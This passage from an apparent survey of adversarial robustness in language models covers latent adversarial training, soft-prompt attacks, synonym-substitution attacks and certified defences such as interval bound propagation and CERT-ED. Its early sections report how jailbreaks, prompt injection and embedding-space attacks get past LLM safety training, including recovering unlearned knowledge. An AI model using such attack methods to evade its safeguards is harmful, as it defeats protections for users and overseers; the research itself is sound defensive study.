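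Latent adversarial training applies the shifts deeper inside the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, shifted the model's intermediate results at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each within its own L2 ball, as well as the input vectors. They expected later layers to represent more abstract features, so training there might remove the harmful behaviour more thoroughly. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate fell from 19.7 to 0.9 percent for GCG, from 8.9 to 3.3 percent for PAIR, and from 48.8 to 6.8 percent for attacks that write the start of the model's answer. Points in these balls are even harder to interpret, because there may be no text that would put the network in that state. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a version that needs no specified harmful answer and reports better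 resistance to jailbreaks with little loss of usefulness. Circuit Breakers, a related defence that also changes how the network represents harmful content, later failed against stronger attacks.

### How far the training carries over to typed attacks

More recent tests confirm that the protection carries over to suffixes and some rewritten prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) tested six attacks on six models. On Vicuna-7B, continuous training reduced GCG's success rate from 84.6 to 12.6 percent and PAIR's from 64.4 to 7.8 percent. The gains were much smaller on Llama 2 7B, where GCG's success rate fell from 41.0 to 23.6 percent and another suffix attack's rose from 5.6 to 8.0 percent. In some cases, training also made the model much less useful. Mistral-7B's answers to ordinary questions beat those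 of an older reference model 91 percent of the time before training and 16 percent of the time after.

Fu and Wang also offer the first theory of why shifting vectors during training should help against typed prompts. They study a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, and prove an upper bound on its error under attack. The bound contains the term A / (σ⁴ + ε⁴), where ε is the radius used in training and σ is the smallest singular value of the embedding matrix (roughly, the factor by which the matrix scales the direction it shrinks most). With the other quantities held fixed, a larger training radius lowers the bound. However, the inputs in this simplified problem are lists of real numbers, which the attacker shifts within a ball of another radius. The proof therefore relates one kind of small numerical shift to another, and applies only by analogy to attacks that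 swap or add whole tokens.

Tests with prompts that read like natural language revealed a more serious limit. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that would plausibly precede a given harmful answer. They compared several kinds of training on Llama 3 8B using 100 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates. Best-of-N tries many randomly altered copies of a request, and the last column counts a request as broken if any attack in the evaluation succeeded.

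| Extra training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Shifted input vectors | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Shifted vectors and GCG suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts with shifted vectors | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

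The fourth row is the method of *MixAT* (2025), which combined the two kinds of attack because models trained on only one generalised poorly. Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with two sources of error. Shifting vectors finds the worst case close to each training prompt, but those prompts are a small sample of the ways to ask for something harmful. A request in the past tense or another language is far from every training prompt. Adding diffusion prompts widens the sample, and the last two rows show that the shifts are still needed.

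The 36 percent figure probably makes the method look better than it is, since the same technique produced both the training prompts and the hardest test prompts. The combined method also reduced the model's compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous from 66 to 46 percent, about the same as training on shifted vectors alone. In these experiments, Hu and colleagues set the radius of the ball to infinity and limited the shifts only by the number of search steps. The ball had previously defined what the model was robust to, but here it was a training setting they could do without.

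For prompt injection, the evidence so far is negative. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore injected instructions, in some runs adding ten adjustable vectors to the injected text. The six versions trained with these vectors had attack success rates between 2.2 and 7.0 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for training on plain text injections. The version with the 2.2 percent rate scored only 25.9 percent on one general knowledge test, compared with 45.2 percent when the search was shorter. They used text attacks for the rest of their work, partly because attackers of deployed systems supply text. Six configurations on one model don't settle the matter, but they show that the benefit seen for jailbreaks doesn't automatically extend to prompt injection.

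### Who can send a vector

Shifted vectors are a practical option for attackers who download an open-weight model, because they can run it on their own computer and feed in any vectors they like instead of using the table of word vectors. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of attacker in *Soft Prompt Threats*. They left the model's weights unchanged, added between one and twenty vectors after a harmful request and adjusted those vectors by gradient steps until the model began to comply.

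Fitting the vectors to each request separately produced at least one answer without a refusal phrase for essentially every request, on all four models tested. This measure favors the attacker because it counts any such answer produced during the search and doesn't check whether the content is correct. A single set of vectors fitted to 130 requests worked 93.6 percent of the time on several hundred others. Fine-tuning the same model to remove its safety training worked 88.8 percent of the time and needed four times as much memory.

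The method also recovered knowledge that a model was supposed to have lost. A version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter answered 3.6 percent of 55 questions about the books, and up to 30.9 percent under attack, although the higher figure allows many tries at each question. The original model answered 34.5 percent.

Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on the size of the vectors, since an attacker who can submit vectors directly has no reason to stay near a real word or inside the ball of small shifts around it. Such an attacker can also retrain the model, so it is doubtful that robustness to shifted vectors would protect an open-weight model for long.

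A user who can only type, by contrast, can choose among the vectors in the model's table but can't send a vector that lies between them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that companies offering a model over the internet usually accept only natural language, and their own software looks up the vectors. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that an attack usually doesn't survive replacing each adversarial vector with the nearest real token, because that token is too far away.

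An attacker who has the model's weights can choose word vectors directly, and so has every option open to an attacker who can only type. Every 20-token suffix is also a sequence of 20 vectors, so a model that withstood every sequence of 20 vectors would withstand every typed suffix of that length. No one has come close to building such a model. The small changes to word vectors used in training are easier to withstand, but they cover hardly any of the prompts a user could type.

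## Word swaps from a list of similar words

In the vector example above, any ball around "good" that was large enough to include "nice" also included "bad". Researchers who study whole-word changes therefore usually work from lists. For each position i in a text x, a list S(x, i) contains the words that may stand there, including the original word. The perturbation set is

**B(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every position i }.**

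Every text in this set has the same number of words as x, with each replacement in the position of the original word. The attacker may swap any number of words unless a budget limits it. Without a budget, the size of the set is the product of the lengths of the lists. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues used have a median of 10^31 variants and a maximum of 10^271.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) describes synonym substitution as the most widely adopted kind of attack on text. Whether the allowed swaps are valid depends on the lists of similar words, which a program generated in most of this research.

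### Building the lists

Many later papers took their lists of similar words, or the method for making them, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues started with GloVe, a widely used collection of word vectors. Vectors of this kind often place opposites close together, so they adjusted the vectors by counter-fitting, which pulls known synonyms together and pushes known antonyms apart. The attack uses the adjusted vectors only to choose replacements, and the classifier under attack has its own vectors.

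To replace a word, their program takes three steps:

1. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in the adjusted space and drops any that are more than 0.5 away.
2. It puts each remaining neighbour into the sentence, uses a language model to score how well it fits the surrounding words, and keeps the best four.
3. It picks the one that most raises the classifier's score for the wrong label.

The program does not change articles or prepositions, and it may change at most 20 percent of the words in a review. It uses a genetic algorithm to find a good combination of swaps. The algorithm keeps 60 altered versions of the review, favours those closest to fooling the classifier, mixes pairs of them word by word, and makes a further swap in each result. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds.

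The attack targeted an LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time) that classified film reviews with 90 percent accuracy. On reviews that the LSTM had labelled correctly, the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time and changed 14.7 percent of the words on average. Repeatedly making the best available swap, without the genetic algorithm, succeeded 52 percent of the time. The LSTM changed its label for one review from negative to positive after swaps such as "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters".

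Alzantot and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered reviews, and 92.3 percent of the answers matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how similar the altered reviews were to the originals, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Their average rating was 2.23, only slightly on the similar side of the 2.5 midpoint.

The software library *TextAttack* (2020) includes this attack with the same limits (eight neighbours, a distance of 0.5 and 20 percent of words), so anyone who runs the standard version also uses its lists of similar words.

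### Making the set definable

Jia and colleagues wanted to prove that no permitted combination of swaps could change a classifier's answer, but the original rules made it hard to tell which combinations were permitted. The genetic attack swaps one word at a time and determines the next options from the current text, so replacing one word can allow or rule out a replacement next to it. The attacker can also replace the same word repeatedly, and several small changes may add up to a large change in meaning. To check whether a given text is permitted, someone would have to find a sequence of permitted swaps that leads to it.

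They changed the rules in three ways. First, they worked out every list from the original text and allowed one swap per position, which gives the simple definition of B(x) above. Second, they used a faster language model that considered six words on either side of the swap, where the original attack considered one. A replacement passes if it lowers the log-probability of that passage by no more than 5. Third, they applied the language-model check only in testing and trained the classifier against all the neighbours, so that the classifier wouldn't depend on a particular language model.

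Under the new rules, the language model checks each replacement against the original words around it, so two neighbouring swaps can both pass even if they make no sense together. The genetic attack rechecks the altered text at each step, so it might have caught this.

Jia and colleagues considered an easier way to get a guarantee, which is to give a word and all its neighbours the same vector so that the classifier can't tell them apart. This would make the classifier useless for reviews, because neighbours have neighbours of their own. Following the links joins 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group, which contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

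### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation (IBP), a method that other researchers had developed for images. IBP finds a lower and an upper limit for every number the network computes, and these limits hold for all the variants of the text.

It starts with the word vectors. At each position, IBP draws the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the permitted words. If φ(w)ⱼ is the jth number in the vector for word w, the sides of the box are

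**ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x, i).**

The limits then pass through the network one layer at a time:

- **Linear layers** compute a·z + b, where z is the layer's input and a and b are fixed weights. The result lies within r of μ, where μ = ½ a·(ℓ + u) + b and r = ½ |a|·(u − ℓ).
- **Activation functions** such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, never decrease as their input grows. Applying the function to the two limits gives the new limits.
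- **Products** of two uncertain numbers, which occur in LSTMs, have their extremes among the four products of the limits.
- **Softmax**, which attention layers use to turn scores into shares, gives a word its largest share when that word's score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits.

IBP ends with a lower and an upper limit on each label's score. If the correct label's lower limit is above every other label's upper limit, no permitted combination of swaps can change the answer.

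### An example by hand

Suppose a classifier reads the two-word review "fine film". The first word may become "nice" or "decent", and the second may become "movie", so there are six possible texts, including the original.

| Position | Word | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fine (original) | (2, 1) |
| 1 | nice | (3, 2) |
| 1 | decent | (2, 0) |
| 2 | film (original) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | movie | (0, 1) |

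The box for the first position runs from 2 to 3 in the first number and from 0 to 2 in the second. The box for the second position runs from 0 to 1 in the first number, and its second number is always 1.

The classifier adds the two word vectors to get (s₁, s₂). It then computes h₁ = ReLU(2s₁ − s₂) and h₂ = ReLU(s₂ − 2), and labels the review positive if the score h₁ − ½h₂ is above zero.

| Quantity | Limits from IBP | Actual range over the six texts |
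|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| s₂ | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| h₁ | 1 to 7 | 2 to 5 |
| h₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Score | 0.5 to 7 | 2 to 5 |

The lower limit on the score is above zero, which proves that all six texts get the label "positive". Trying all six would be just as easy, but the work for IBP grows with the length of the review, not with the number of combinations.

The limits are also looser than they need to be. A score of 0.5 would require a first word with the vector (2, 2), which combines the first number from "fine" with the second from "nice". That vector is a corner of the box, but no permitted word has it. If the classifier subtracted 1 from every score, all six texts would still be positive, with a lowest score of 1, but the lower limit from IBP would be −0.5, so IBP would give no certificate.

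### Training on the upper bound

On an ordinary network, the limits are so loose that IBP proves almost nothing. Jia and colleagues therefore made tight limits part of the training goal. For each training text, IBP gives an upper bound on the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They minimised

**(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss,**

with κ = 0.8 for film reviews. Two further choices helped. They began with the boxes shrunk to the original words' vectors and gradually let them grow to full size. Starting at full size cost their best network about five points of certified accuracy. They also added a trainable layer that transforms each word vector before IBP draws the box, which lets the network move a word and its neighbours into a compact shape. Without this layer, they could not certify more than 52.2 percent of the reviews they used for development.

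The table shows results on 1,000 film reviews for a convolutional network, which processes short runs of neighbouring words. Data augmentation means adding four copies of each review, with words swapped at random, to the training data.

| Training | Correct under the genetic attack | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| On the upper bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

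The share of reviews on which the network withstands every permitted variant lies between the figures in the two columns. Those figures differ by less than one percentage point for the network trained on the upper bound, but by almost 35 points for the one trained with data augmentation, where a better attack might have made the accuracy under attack much lower. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

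Data augmentation did much better on a task with short sentences, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 70.8 percent under attack, compared with 75.0 percent for the best network trained on the upper bound. Short sentences have fewer words to swap, so random copies can cover more of the possible combinations.

Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81 percent, from 89 percent with ordinary training. The network also scored only 86 percent on its training reviews, so it was not just memorising them. Jia and colleagues suggest that the many permitted swaps may add noise, or that better optimisation or tighter bounds would help.

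They also noticed that a classifier could gain certificates without becoming usefully more robust. An attacker in this setting can't change a word that has no list, so training rewards the classifier for relying on such words. To address this, they deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary from each review before classifying it. But 24,389 of the words inside the vocabulary, nearly half, have no list either. A classifier could still learn to rely on those words, and a real attacker could change them.

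*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) still uses these lists. It applies IBP, with boxes around up to eight counter-fitted neighbours, to newer networks such as Mamba, which can read a text of any length with a fixed amount of memory. The paper also helps explain why Jia and colleagues got weaker results for LSTMs, with 63.0 percent certified. When a network rotates its internal state from one word to the next, IBP has to draw a larger upright box around the tilted one, and this growth compounds over a long text. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM in which the effect of a small change dies away, yet the limits from IBP never settle to a width below 0.94. Mamba avoids this loss, though its limits can still be loose for other reasons.

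Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, instead bound both how steeply the output can change as the word vectors change and how quickly that steepness can vary. They report 90.7 percent certified accuracy on a Yahoo dataset, about 23 points higher than an earlier method that bounded only the steepness.

### Whether the swaps keep the meaning

All of these certificates assume that the right label stays the same throughout B(x). Jia and colleagues based that assumption on the volunteers' answers in the 2018 study, but some of the altered reviews they print, which they chose at random, give some reason to doubt it. In one, "worst" in "the worst writing and directing" becomes "toughest", and in another a "badly written" show becomes "desperately written". Both reviews are still plainly negative overall, but mostly because of the words that didn't change.

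The most thorough early check covered the genetic attack and TextFooler. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the classifier's output, then replaces those first. It considers up to 50 neighbours in the counter-fitted space for each replacement. The replacement must be the same part of speech as the original, and the new sentence must be close to the old one according to a sentence encoder, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors. On film reviews, the attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 percent by changing 6.1 percent of the words.

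Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether an attack's changes preserved the meaning of a sentence, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They thought earlier surveys were wrong to ask about similarity, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. They proposed that an attack should average at least 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one successful attack, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 50 percent of TextFooler's texts and 32 percent of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals.

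They then looked for limits that matched people's judgement. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for sentences, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. They also rejected any swap that the grammar checker flagged, but left TextFooler's search method unchanged. The table shows the attack's success rate against BERT classifiers before and after these changes, with the average meaning rating where they collected one.

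| Dataset | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (long) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Film reviews (one sentence) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

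Most of the drop came from the limit on swapped words. When Morris and colleagues removed that limit and kept the other two, the success rate rose to between 52.9 and 87.1 percent, depending on the dataset.

They also separated the effect of the search method from the effect of the limits. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than those of the genetic attack because it allowed more swaps, not because its search was better. On the one-sentence film reviews, under TextFooler's original limits, the genetic search succeeded 95.0 percent of the time and TextFooler's own search 91.1 percent. Under the stricter limits, the figures were 12.0 and 10.6 percent. Changing the search method changed the success rate by at most four points, while changing the permitted swaps changed it by about eighty. TextFooler's search does need far fewer queries to the classifier, at 77 per text against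 more than 3,000.

### How many of the words are synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the candidate words themselves. They took news stories that TextFooler had attacked and looked up the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of each word it had changed. They sorted these neighbours using WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms by sense.

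| Kind of candidate | Average number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense the text uses | 0.22 |
| Synonym in some other sense | 1.01 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

Counter-fitting kept antonyms out, as intended, but brought in very few synonyms. The figures may make the lists look worse than they are. Nobody rated the 27 words in the last row, and some may be good replacements that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms. Jia and colleagues also allow only the nearest eight words, which should be better on average than the nearest 30. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses counter-fitted vectors to attack large language models acting as classifiers. It calls each replacement a "previously vetted synonym", but the vetting consists only of measuring the distance between two vectors.

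An attack that takes synonyms from a dictionary such as WordNet can still choose words with the wrong sense if it ignores context. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" could become "commend", but WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate", which belong to a different sense. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet, and found that only 20.2 percent matched the sense of the original word. Another 75.4 percent were synonyms in the wrong sense.

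The filters meant to remove bad swaps also worked poorly. Similarity between word vectors was only slightly better than guessing at separating synonyms for the right sense of a word from synonyms for the wrong sense. It was also higher for other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", than for real synonyms. Sentence encoders gave almost the same score whether the new words were synonyms or antonyms. The grammar checker missed most wrong verb forms. When Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs to the wrong form in each of 1,039 correct news texts, the checker reported 0.97 errors per text.

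These weaknesses affect the stricter attack too. Raising the similarity threshold favours swaps to other forms of the same word, and the grammar checker often lets them through. In one example that Morris and colleagues chose to illustrate their stricter attack, BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

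Chiang and Lee consider most such swaps invalid because they tend to break the grammar. But "Skip the films" is still a fair test of a sentiment classifier, even if it reads awkwardly, because nobody would take it as praise and so its label stays the same.

### What readers see

In the largest survey of readers, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people a mixture of original reviews and reviews that nine word-based attacks had altered. The participants judged separately whether each review was positive or negative, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They suspected 60.3 percent of the altered reviews, compared with 21.4 percent of the originals.

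They gave 28.1 percent of the altered texts a different label from the one in the dataset. They also disagreed with the dataset on 11.2 percent of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 points of the disagreement. The nine attacks differ greatly from one another, and the table shows four of them. FGA is the version of the genetic attack that Jia and colleagues developed, and BAE replaces words with ones that BERT predicts would fill the gap.

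| Text | Readers agreed with the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

For reviews altered by TextFooler and FGA, readers' agreement with the label was not significantly lower than for unaltered reviews. Counter-fitted lists thus seem to preserve sentiment reasonably well, which is all a sentiment certificate needs, even though readers notice the changes and doubt that the meaning has survived. The result may not extend to other tasks. Reviewers usually express their verdict several times, so it can still be clear after one or two of those words are swapped, but a single swap can change the meaning of a factual claim. The survey also covered only reviews of up to 50 words.

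Validity got much worse when an attack on misinformation classifiers used no list of similar words. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a program that removed words or replaced them with a language model's suggestions. Human evaluators judged that 7 percent of the sampled texts kept the original meaning, 63 percent changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. The language model suggested words that fit the sentence, which often include antonyms as well as synonyms.

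### Lists that are too loose or too narrow

A loose list makes a classifier look weaker than it is, because the attack's success rate then includes texts whose meaning has changed. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, such texts could account for most of a success rate above 80 percent. The stricter figure, below 20 percent, is probably too low, because a similarity threshold of 0.9 also excludes many good synonyms, some of which might have fooled the classifier. The evidence supports a rate somewhere between the two, but nobody has a reliable automatic test for valid swaps that would narrow it down.

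A list that includes words with different meanings also affects training. If the list for "worst" includes "toughest", training for certified robustness pushes the classifier to treat the two words alike, even in reviews where the difference matters.

A proof based on a narrow list does not cover words outside it. Bouri and colleagues point out that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym list, which they say is often unrealistic. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the attacker uses other words. They trained classifiers on single-sentence film reviews, some normally and some with Jia and colleagues' robust training method. For a convolutional network, robust training reduced the genetic attack's success rate from 62 to 23 percent. It reduced the success rate of BAE, which can use words outside the list, only from 71.0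 to 64.4 percent.

Some of BAE's attacks succeed because they change the text's correct label. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, BAE replaced "bad" with "great", and the classifier correctly changed its answer to positive. Readers in the 2023 survey agreed with the original label on just over half of BAE's texts. The 64.4 percent therefore overstates the weakness of the robust network, but the small drop still suggests that robustness to listed words carried over poorly to unlisted ones. Certificates for arbitrary word substitution avoid this gap by limiting how many words may change rather than relying on a list.

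The guarantee also applies only to swaps from the exact text that IBP checked. Zhang and colleagues looked for a slightly different sentence, not necessarily with the same meaning, in which a single listed synonym would change the robust network's answer. They found such a sentence for 96 percent of the test sentences, by changing an average of 1.3 words. One review compared a film to a bad school production of "grease". After they changed "grease" to "musicals", swapping "bad" for "unhealthy" changed a robustly trained classifier's answer.

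As that pair suggests, not every listed swap is fair. When people labelled a sample of these sentences before and after the swap, 71 percent kept the same sentiment. But the figure was only 85 percent for the original test sentences, so part of the shortfall comes from the lists or from disagreement among readers. The weakness matters most when attackers can choose their starting text, because they could begin with the neighbouring sentence.

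## Edit distance over characters and words

Certificates for listed synonyms assume that the attacker leaves every word in its place, but an attacker can also add and remove words. Putting "Please" in front of "Skip the film and buy the soundtrack" turns seven words into eight, which leaves the Hamming distance undefined. Even comparing only the first seven positions would show a difference at every one, because each original word has moved along by one. The word-level Levenshtein distance between the two sentences is 1, because it counts the added word as a single edit.

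A program computes the Levenshtein distance between two texts by comparing their first words. If the words match, it drops both and adds nothing to the distance. If they differ, it adds 1 and chooses whichever of three options gives the lowest total: dropping the word from the first text (a deletion), dropping the word from the second (an insertion), or dropping both (a substitution). It repeats this with the remaining words until one text runs out, then adds 1 for each word left in the other. The same procedure works for characters.

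A certificate with a Hamming radius of 5 covers every text with up to five replaced words. It doesn't cover a text with even one inserted word, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues note in *CERT-ED* (2024). The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to that text. The more recent *CluCERT* (2025), which is meant for large language models, still defines its radius by Hamming distance.

Interval bound propagation has the same restriction because it draws one box of word vectors for each position in a text of fixed length. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that dropping the synonym lists doesn't help either. If any word may replace any other, each box has to contain the whole vocabulary, so the boxes together cover every text of that length.

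Character attacks had used a wider range of edits for years. HotFlip, from 2018, uses the model's gradients to estimate which character changes would do the most damage. TextBugger, from about a year later, mixes word replacements with typing tricks such as inserted spaces and swapped letters. The 2019 keyboard-typo certificates covered only replaced letters, so a news text had at most 722 one-typo variants. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any single character to be inserted, deleted or replaced, which raised the maximum to 85,686.

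### Deleting words at random

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, found a way to certify all three kinds of edit by randomized smoothing. They developed it for malware detection, and CERT-ED extends it to text and to more than two labels. (This group, led by Zhuoqun Huang, is separate from the one behind the keyboard-typo experiment.) CERT-ED works as follows:

1. It copies the text and deletes each word with probability p, keeping the remaining words in order.
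2. It classifies the copy with an ordinary language model, which the researchers have trained on texts with words deleted in the same way.
3. It repeats this for 1,000 copies and takes the majority answer, then uses 4,000 more copies to estimate the vote shares.
4. It converts the vote shares into a radius.

Randomly deleting words protects against inserted and replaced words because it can remove the attacker's changes. Suppose an attacker has replaced r words, and each word is deleted independently with probability p. A random copy of the altered text loses all r replacements with probability p^r, leaving a copy that the original text could have produced with the same probability. The two texts therefore produce matching copies at least that often, so no label's vote share can differ between them by more than 1 − p^r. The argument for insertions and deletions is similar, and uses the longest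 sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

Let m₁ be a lower bound on the winning label's share and m₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. In the worst case the winner loses 1 − p^r and the runner-up gains as much. The winner does not fall behind as long as

m₁ − (1 − p^r) ≥ m₂ + (1 − p^r), or p^r ≥ (2 + m₂ − m₁)/2.

The largest whole number r that satisfies this is the certified radius:

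**r = ⌊log_p((2 + m₂ − m₁)/2)⌋.**

Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

### Three radii from the same votes

Suppose p = 0.9, m₁ = 0.95 and m₂ = 0.05. The fraction is then 0.55, its logarithm to base 0.9 is 5.67, and the radius is 5. Replacing five words can move each share by up to 41 points, so the winner still leads by at least 54 to 46. Replacing six could move each share by up to 47 points, which is enough to reverse the result.

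If the attacker can make only some kinds of edit, the formula changes.

| The attacker may | Number inside the logarithm | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Insert, delete and substitute | (2 + m₂ − m₁)/2 = 0.55 | 5 |
| Only delete | 1/(1 + m₁ − m₂) = 0.526 | 6 |
| Only insert | 1 + m₂ − m₁ = 0.10 | 21 |

The same model, with the same votes on the same text, is provably robust to 5 edits or to 21, depending on which types of edit the claim allows.

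The large radius for insertions comes from taking the votes on the text as received, after any attack. Suppose that text contains 21 words an attacker inserted. About 10.9 percent of its random copies lose all 21, and those are also random copies of the original text. The losing labels together got at most 5 percent of the total vote, so even if all those votes fell in this group, the winner would still lead there by 5.9 to 5, and the original text must get the same label.

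If the defender took the votes on the clean text and asked what an attacker could do to it, the radii would swap, to 6 for insertions and 21 for deletions. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that a defender who receives an altered text has to reason backwards to the clean one, and undoing an insertion means making a deletion. A radius for one kind of edit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which text the votes came from. The radius for all edits is the same either way.

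### A ceiling set by the deletion rate

Even a perfect vote, with m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0, leaves ½ inside the logarithm. At p = 0.9 the formula then gives 6.58, so no classifier can have an all-edits radius above 6. Raising this limit requires deleting more words. The table gives the limit at several deletion rates, with CERT-ED's accuracy on unaltered text and its median certified radius on two datasets. The news items average 38 words and the emails in the spam dataset average 228.

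| Deletion rate | Ceiling | News topics: accuracy, median radius | Spam: accuracy, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 95.1%, 1 | 98.5%, 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.3%, 2 | 97.8%, 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.7%, 3 | 97.8%, 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.1%, 0 | 84.2%, 25 |

On the spam dataset, the median radii at 80 and 90 percent deletion equal the maximum possible at those rates, so they reflect the deletion rate more than the classifier. The classifier was just as accurate at 95 percent, when an average email had about 11 words left. At 99 percent, news items have less than half a word left on average, and accuracy falls to the level of random guessing among four topics.

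Computer programs are long enough that a model can still classify them after much heavier deletion. The RS-Del malware detector had a certified accuracy of 91 percent at a radius of 128 bytes. Certifying that radius with an ordinary majority vote requires deleting at least 99.46 percent of the file. Checking every variant within the radius would take more than 10^308 runs of the model.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) made the deletion rate depend on text length. If a text of average length loses 90 percent of its words, a text twice as long loses 95 percent, so about the same number of words remain. This method and a more finely tuned version raised the mean certified radius by over 50 percent on average across four datasets, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by no more than two points.

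### CERT-ED against RanMASK and Text-CRS

The CERT-ED experiments used RanMASK, a certificate for Hamming distance, as their main comparison. Both methods take a vote over randomly altered copies of the text, but RanMASK replaces words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the same idea to search rankings, explains why masking works: if the attacker changed only a few words and the defence hides many at random, a copy seldom shows all of the changed words, and those still visible are usually too few to fool the model.

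For each dataset, the table shows the best of three deletion or masking rates. The radii are medians, in words.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | RanMASK: accuracy, radius | CERT-ED: accuracy, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9%, 2 | 93.3%, 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 |
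| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1%, 7 | 92.1%, 8 |

The radii are nearly identical, but a radius of 6 is a stronger guarantee from CERT-ED because it covers added and deleted words as well as everything in RanMASK's set. CERT-ED is almost as accurate as RanMASK and runs about three times as fast because its copies are shorter. The RanMASK figures may be somewhat low. At 90 percent masking on the news topics, *MaskPure* (2024) lists a median of 5 words for RanMASK, while the CERT-ED experiments imply 3 or 4.

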